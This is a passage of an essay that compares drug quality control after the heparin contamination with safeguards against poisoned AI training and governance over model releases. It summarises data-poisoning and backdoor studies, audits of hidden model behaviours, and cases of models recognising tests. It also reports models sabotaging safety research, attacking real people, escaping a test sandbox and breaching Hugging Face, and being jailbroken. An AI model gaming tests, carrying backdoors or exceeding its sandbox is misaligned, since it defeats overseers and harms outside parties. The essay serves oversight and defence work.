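Hospitals use heparin to stop blood from clotting during dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from animals, often pig intestines. Baxter International, an American supplier, relied on an ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories, an American company that had the raw material processed in China.

Natural heparin is a mixture of sugar chains of different lengths, so it is harder to describe chemically than a simple drug such as aspirin. The early official standards therefore tested its effects instead. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, laboratories compared a sample's effect on clotting with that of a known control and accepted anything strong enough as heparin. The standards were based on the assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker and therefore fail.

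The contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), slows clotting as heparin does, which we wouldn't expect of water or leftover protein. OSCS is a chemically altered form of a cheap material that manufacturers get from animal cartilage. Suppose a lot needs 90% of its labelled strength to pass. If someone replaces a fifth of the heparin with chalk, the lot has 80% and fails. If they replace that fifth with something half as strong as heparin, the lot has 90% and passes.

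A fifth is a realistic share, since one contaminated sample that researchers studied was 19.3% OSCS by weight, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Testing more samples from the same lot would not have helped, because all of them probably contained the contaminant and would also have passed.

The contamination was almost certainly deliberate. *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization* explains that investigators reached this conclusion because OSCS does not exist in nature. Some later researchers reported a mixture of chemically altered substances, probably from heparin production waste, but waste seems unlikely to make up a fifth of a lot by accident. Whoever added the contaminant only needed to know how buyers tested heparin, not what the contaminant would do to patients.

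Something similar happened with Chinese milk in 2008. Laboratories estimated the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen, and suppliers who had watered down their milk added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. About 300,000 children fell ill, and officials attributed six deaths to the milk. In both cases, laboratories tested for something easier to measure than the property they cared about, and somebody found a cheap way to pass the test.

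A quality unit had full legal authority to reject the contaminated heparin, but a passing result gave it no reason to do so.

### How doctors and chemists found it

In 2008, US health authorities received several alerts about sudden allergic-type reactions in dialysis patients. Many patients had low blood pressure, nausea and shortness of breath within 30 minutes of receiving heparin.

Blossom and colleagues investigated the outbreak by matching reactions to heparin lots. Their abstract, posted by the Saudi drug regulator SFDA, covers 130 reactions with lot information. In 128 of these, the hospital or clinic had contaminated heparin on the premises. The patient might still have received clean heparin, since a clinic could stock both. But in 54 cases the investigators knew which lot the patient had received, and in 52 of those the lot was contaminated. As with the Winthrop tablets in 1941,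 investigators could use lot numbers to connect the harm to particular material. Baxter recalled its heparin, and NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, notes that no further cases were reported.

Kishimoto and colleagues then tested the link in the laboratory. They screened 29 lots from FDA without knowing which had been associated with reactions. All 13 of the associated lots contained OSCS, according to HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System*. The contaminant set off a chain of chemical reactions in human plasma that can release bradykinin, a substance that lowers blood pressure. In one experiment, contaminated heparin had this effect at two lower concentrations but not at the highest, so a laboratory that tested only the highest would have missed it.

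Identifying the contaminant took many laboratories and several methods. The most informative was probably nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures the radio frequencies at which a sample's atoms respond in a strong magnetic field. These frequencies depend on each atom's chemical surroundings, so a foreign substance adds its own peaks to the pattern. By June 2008, Guerrini and colleagues had identified the main contaminant as OSCS.

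NMR could also find contamination that had not made anyone ill. In *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs*, Brazilian researchers report seeing the telltale peak in heparin from their own hospital, where OSCS made up about 5% of the preparations. A second method confirmed the finding. None of the patients who received this heparin had an allergic reaction or a sudden drop in blood pressure. Laboratory tests showed that the contaminant had lost its harmful effect, perhaps through a chemical change in transport or storage.

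The US Pharmacopeia added NMR and capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how they move in an electric field, to its official heparin tests in 2008. These tests are also public and fixed, so a cheat can study them. But passing them with a substitute is much harder, though perhaps not impossible, because the substitute now has to resemble heparin chemically as well as slow clotting, and still be cheap enough to be profitable.

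### How many people the heparin harmed

The Brazilian researchers cite 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious adverse events, while *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* cites more than 100 deaths in North America alone. A count of deaths after heparin does not show how many the contaminant caused, because patients on dialysis or having heart surgery are often already very ill.

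There is good evidence that the contaminant caused harm. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* found a very large rise in the rate of reported reactions during the contamination period. Low blood pressure and stomach symptoms, which researchers associate with OSCS, appeared more than twice as often. Publicity may have led doctors to report more cases, and other reactions surely went unreported, so the true toll could be lower or higher than the published figures.

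Serious reactions were also rare among exposed patients. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, thought it likely that millions of American patients received contaminated heparin. If two million did, the 785 serious reports would be about one for every 2,500 patients. Most doctors would never see a case, and one who did might blame the dialysis machine or the patient's illness, so a national reporting system was needed to find the pattern.

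An AI company can also collect reports from users, but those reports would be less useful for detecting a backdoor, which might affect only one customer. That customer could easily mistake a planted security hole for an ordinary programming error.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

AI developers used to take comfort in the argument that an attacker would need to plant more bad documents to poison a larger dataset, because a fixed number becomes a smaller share of the whole. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

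That argument now looks wrong. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests models), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. They ran each of the 24 set-ups three times, which made 72 models.

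The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had noticeably deteriorated.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned the backdoor and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

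Further experiments suggest that the result applies to more than gibberish. The researchers trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. They also poisoned post-training data so that a model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

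The poisoned models would have been hard to spot in ordinary use. In the post-training experiments, they did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests of ability. They also mostly behaved normally when given a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would probably have seen nothing unusual.

However, these backdoors were very simple. A model that writes gibberish on cue needs to learn one association, whereas a secretly loyal model would have to recognise when its principal's interests are at stake and work out how to serve them. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small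 compared with today's leading models. The study therefore shows that a large dataset is poor protection, but it does not show that 250 documents could give a leading model a secret loyalty.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose an insider has put 250 bad documents into a dataset of a billion, and reviewers read a million documents chosen at random. One document in four million is bad, so by the same formula as for tablets, the chance that their sample includes at least one is about 22%. For a 95% chance, they would have to read 12 million documents. At a minute per document, that would take 100 people about a year.

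Even then, the reviewers have to recognise a bad document. A single page with an odd phrase may look like ordinary internet junk.

An AI reviewer could read all billion documents. If it recognised only 10% of the 250 bad ones and wrongly flagged one clean document in 100,000, it would flag 25 bad documents and about 10,000 clean ones. One person could read those in about a month, so even a mediocre AI reviewer might be quite useful.

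But this calculation treats the bad documents as ordinary defects. If the insider can try documents on the reviewer first, they can keep rewriting until all 250 pass, and the detection rate falls from 10% to zero. As with heparin, the material has then been made to pass the test. A company should therefore keep its review methods from the people who supply the data, and change them from time to time. A reviewer that only the unit can use protects better than a slightly more accurate one that the whole training team uses.

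Targeted search can do much better than random reading. Reviewers could look for unusual phrases that recur in unrelated documents, or read more closely where somebody changed a dataset late or without a clear reason. Suppose they suspect a source that supplied a million documents, including all 250 bad ones. A random sample of 12,000 documents from that source would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. That is a thousandth of the reading that the whole dataset would need.

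Companies can already search on this scale. In 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The company later found that it had left out some transcripts from tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

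The first search failed because it covered too few places, an easy mistake with a targeted search. The second search is encouraging, but it was easier than finding poisoned data because Anthropic knew what signs to look for and no insider had written the transcripts to evade the search.

Provenance records, which show where each document came from and who added or changed it, would help reviewers decide where to look. If someone finds one bad document, reviewers could also use the records to find everything else that came from the same person or source, much as investigators used lot numbers to find the other contaminated heparin. The records are less useful for text from public websites, where the author may be anonymous. An insider who can alter the records can also use them to conceal what they did.

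### Auditing the finished model

A company can also look for hidden behaviour in the model itself. Researchers test how well this works by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether an auditor can find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers trained some models on example conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to disclose it.

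The auditor was also an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the auditor could use | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from a standard set of 106 test scenarios | 30.9% |
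| Chat, plus a method that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Of the tools here, the standard scenarios most resemble the old heparin test. They mostly gave the model opportunities for serious sabotage, so they were poorly suited to detecting many of the planted behaviours. They did help the auditor find one, excessive deference to users, in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. The best tool was more like NMR in that it gave the auditor a wide variety of responses without requiring it to know in advance what to look for.

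Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models that learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training. An insider can choose the method that is hardest to detect, so a quality unit should give more weight to the results on the difficult models than to the average.

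Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity gave the auditor limited help. On average, they raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier document-trained models, but the rate stayed at about 34% on conversation-trained models. Some tools worked well on their own but helped the auditor little, because it sometimes used them too rarely or could not separate the useful evidence from the noise. A quality unit with good equipment but too little practice using it could easily have the same problem.

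None of the set-ups let the auditor read the model's training data. That may be a serious handicap, since that data gave the best evidence in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. An auditor who has the data may be able to read the examples that taught the behaviour, rather than having to guess what could bring it out in the finished model.

AuditBench probably understates what a good auditor could do today, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model with a limited budget. But the test was also too easy in one respect, because every model had something to find and the auditor never had to decide whether a model was sound. The success rates therefore don't show how often the auditor would flag a clean model, and a quality unit that raised frequent false alarms would soon have its vetoes challenged.

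### Models that suspect a test

A contaminated drug has the same composition in the laboratory as in the hospital, but a model can behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. A hidden disposition might therefore not show up even if nobody outside the quality unit has seen the test.

Models now very often consider whether they are being tested. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a summary of its tests of models before release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in the technical report behind the summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties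 that let people oversee AI systems were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had also become more aware of tests, going from almost no awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

The 96% figure does not measure how often Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic's audits are more informative, because its investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity and judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. They found that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave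 little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting and obvious shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative.

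By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

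The two results may be compatible, because peralice's extra line mentioned agent behaviour, which also hinted at the purpose. If so, a tester should worry more about whether a model can guess what the tester wants than about whether it suspects a test. The clotting test had a similar weakness, because the cheat knew which property the buyers measured.

Neither study involved a model that someone had deliberately corrupted. The ability to recognize tests matters more for a secretly loyal model that decides for itself when to act than for an ordinary backdoor. An insider who planted such a loyalty might not need to find out what the quality unit's tests contained, because the model could recognize the tests when they were run.

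In a 2026 audit, UK AISI placed models in scenarios where earlier steps had begun to sabotage safety research, and checked whether the models continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI advised caution with these figures because models increasingly recognise tests and the scenarios covered only some kinds of bad behaviour. Opus 4.7's result could mean that it would not sabotage research, or that it recognised the scenario.

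Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. AuditBench's results suggest that a clean audit would be weak evidence for a low rating, so such a rating needs to depend largely on controlling who can change the training.

Testers can make a test harder to recognise or cheat in several ways. The model evaluator Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals, partly because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Testers with this access can also alter the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people actively search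 for problems. It also covers simulations of real use, which should be harder for a model to distinguish from actual use than artificial scenarios are.

A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

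They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A quality unit for models would need a rule like this, as drug makers did for failed tests after the Barr case, because a training team with a deadline will be tempted to explain a failure by saying that the model knew the situation was not real. If a model suspected a test, a pass deserves at least as much doubt as a failure.

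## Who can block a model release inside AI companies today?

At the leading AI companies, senior managers usually decide whether to release a model. OpenAI also has a board committee that can stop a release and has formally asked for a delay twice. Anthropic requires approval from both the chief executive and a designated officer. Neither company's published rules give anyone a clear veto over training data, and the main American state laws and the EU's code of practice don't require one. Outside reviewers see much more than they did a year ago, but they can only report what they find.

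### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, assesses the risks of new models and recommends safeguards. The group has no veto, because the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations" under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI (2025) described its Safety and Security Committee as a board committee that oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has resolved any safety concerns. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders. The committee stayed with the nonprofit that oversees the corporation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release. The attorneys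 general of California and Delaware had insisted on concessions of this kind before allowing the reorganisation.

The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. His account is better evidence of a working veto than any policy document, but OpenAI hasn't said which models were delayed or why, so it's unclear whether the committee had caught something dangerous or was waiting for paperwork.

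The committee's independence is also limited. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board when Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026. OpenAI had agreed to add, within a year of the reorganisation, a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but had not done so after ten months. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. Emergent's quality unit had a similar weakness. OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the committee may stop.

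The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, so reviewers can intervene before release. Because the requirement depends on capability, it would not help much against an insider who gives a model a secret loyalty without making it more capable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, an unusually detailed account of its bad decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

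The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it informally called a "vibe check". Some of them said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. They did not identify the real problem, which was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy.

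OpenAI gave good test results more weight than a vague misgiving and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A drug manufacturer's quality unit could have held back a drug over an unexplained discrepancy comparable to the testers' misgivings, but nobody at OpenAI had to explain those misgivings before the launch.

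OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block future launches, even if it could measure them only indirectly and the user trials looked good. It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add tests for sycophancy. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI made the commitment to block launches as a company and did not give the testers a veto, so a manager who trusts the quantitative results may still make the decision.

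### Models that do damage before release

A veto over public release would not have prevented OpenAI's most serious known incident of 2026, which happened during model testing. In July, the company disclosed that the models had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them joined the attack.

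People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI has since assigned its Safety and Security Committee to oversee the investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

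Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A drug maker that tests only finished tablets has the same weakness, but an AI model can also attack another company while it is still in development.

OpenAI did eventually pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that scores a model's answers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was strengthening its safeguards and rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* at the time. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause. A developer can therefore interrupt even a run this large, but OpenAI did so only after the damage had occurred.

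### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The officer's listed duties include approving such decisions. On a plain reading, either could block a release by withholding approval, but the policy's governance section doesn't cover what happens if they disagree.

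The governance section also doesn't specify who appoints or removes the officer, or require the officer to be independent of the teams that train models. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone in that position understands the models very well but has strong reasons to want them released. Such an appointment would probably not meet the Q7 guideline's requirement of independence from production.

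Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, to choose some of its directors. The Trust and the board usually hear about a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. Both bodies receive the Risk Report (Anthropic's regular assessment of its models' dangers) and the internal feedback on it.

The Trust and the board must approve a Risk Report in one situation, when Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry and a major part of its case for going ahead is that its own models add relatively little to that risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also treats this as a special case. An extra check is useful here because a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to argue that its own contribution is small. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether that argument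 played a major role.

The policy also lets the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers when Anthropic commissions a full review. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to someone other than the officer, and if the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. A rule like this could have helped at Akorn, where the head of quality approved false data.

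Internal use is less tightly controlled. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so it can start using a model internally between reports. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Under the policy, staff don't have to wait for that analysis before using the model, though somebody may well have reviewed the model by then.

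Before its models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic also wants to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and for training data that conflict with the model's published principles. This would make tampering by insiders easier to find, but the plan doesn't give anyone the power to reject a dataset. The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to restrain everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", but Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

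### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases", according to Google (2026), so presumably it can also refuse them. A separate council on advanced AI includes senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In its description of the two bodies, Google doesn't say who sits on the forum or whether the chief executive can overrule it.

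Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks. According to a summary by the website ConductAtlas, a model that needs a safety case, a written argument that its risks are acceptable, can become generally available only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approves the case. That body can therefore block a release, but the wording doesn't identify it. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the framework as an improvement on the previous version but calls its new governance section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

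Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require changes. In its own 2025 framework, xAI planned to make specific people responsible for specific risks, which is different from giving someone the power to stop a release. Both companies may have changed their procedures since.

| Body | Advises or blocks? | Who sits on it, and who chooses them? | Who can overrule it? | Does it cover training data and checkpoints? |
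|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Leaders from across the company | The company's leadership | It assesses models in development by capability. No stated veto over data. |
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt a release | Part-time members of the nonprofit's board | Nobody in management, on paper. The contract is unpublished. | It oversees safety in development. Its power over data is undisclosed. |
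| Anthropic, chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Can block | The policy doesn't say who appoints the officer | Not stated | They approve development decisions. No stated veto over data. |
| Anthropic, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Usually told afterwards. Both must approve in one special case. | The Trust chooses some directors | Not stated | No stated veto over data |
| Google DeepMind, Launch Review forum | Approves releases | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

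### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such access in September and compared the arrangement to regulators' occasional practice of placing supervisors inside banks.

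The right to publish is much stronger than it was a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text. Anthropic could likewise have vetoed or cut any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it cut nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions that METR publishes. Anthropic can still redact information that isn't public, but METR can disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

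METR published its first results under these terms on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is plausible, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning.

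METR disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR could only publish that opinion, as it had no power to stop Anthropic from using the models.

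*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered "No" before METR's access began. Gyges argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, quoting METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The November review is some evidence against the worry about closeness, since METR's ties did not stop it from publishing an unwelcome finding. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This still holds, because Anthropic granted the access and can presumably end it.

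### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access includes material that the published rules of the internal release bodies hardly mention. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will be able to examine selected checkpoints and relevant training data. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

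The other two have different jobs. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

Each organisation has its own terms. Under Apollo's, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

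Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This leaves a serious gap, because a compromised model can do harm before public release.

However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can take concerns to it directly. This may be the most useful of the terms, because the committee can stop a release but seems to have no staff of its own to investigate one. Transluce's findings will reach the committee without passing through OpenAI's managers first.

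OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls well short of this promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

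The limit on conversations could matter a great deal if someone has tampered with a model. At Ranbaxy, an employee alerted the authorities, but an employee who has to go through the company first may keep quiet.

Even a capable outside tester can't delay a launch. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, in just six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI was unable to verify the final version of the safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The fix may have worked, but the public had no independent confirmation.

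### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the governance practices inside the company that make sure staff carry out the framework. The law lets the company choose those practices and doesn't require it to give anyone the power to veto a release.

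OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with this law and the European rules, shows how little detail a company may give. Its section on responsibility mentions internal governance structures and regular compliance reviews, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more on who makes decisions.

A company that does write a veto into its framework has to follow it. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI could face penalties under SB 53 for breaking its own *Frontier Governance Framework*. US drug regulations similarly require a quality unit to follow its own written procedures. But the risk of penalties also gives a company a reason to promise less. Under the new framework, OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts, and the framework mostly covers models released externally. The older *Preparedness Framework* goes further on both points. OpenAI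 says it will keep using the older document where its practices go beyond the law, but California enforces the newer, weaker one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it also requires published safety frameworks, and large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor might discover that executives had ignored an internal veto, but only at a company that had chosen to create one.

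The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who is responsible for what. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that accept the safety chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, for managing them, and for checking that the process works. At least one senior executive must support and monitor the work on those risks, and that executive can't also be in charge of research or product development.

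This is the closest any of these rules comes to the independence that the guideline for active ingredients requires. The code also bars a company from going ahead with a model if it finds the risks unacceptable. But the company makes that finding itself, and the code doesn't require the independent executive to agree.

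## What would a quality unit approve in model training?

A quality unit in an AI company could approve training data before it is used, the written plan for a training run, selected checkpoints during the run, and each new use of the finished model. No law prescribes such a procedure for models, so the details have to come from drug manufacturing by analogy. Most of the analogy works fairly well, but it is weakest on the standard the unit would apply, because nobody has written a specification for a model's goals comparable to the limits on a tablet's strength.

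### From ingredients to deployment

| Stage | The unit receives | It checks | It signs | It can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients: datasets, reward models, training environments | The files, a record of their origin, and their hashes | That nobody has altered the files, and that a review of the contents found nothing suspicious | A release for use in a named run | to let the run load the file |
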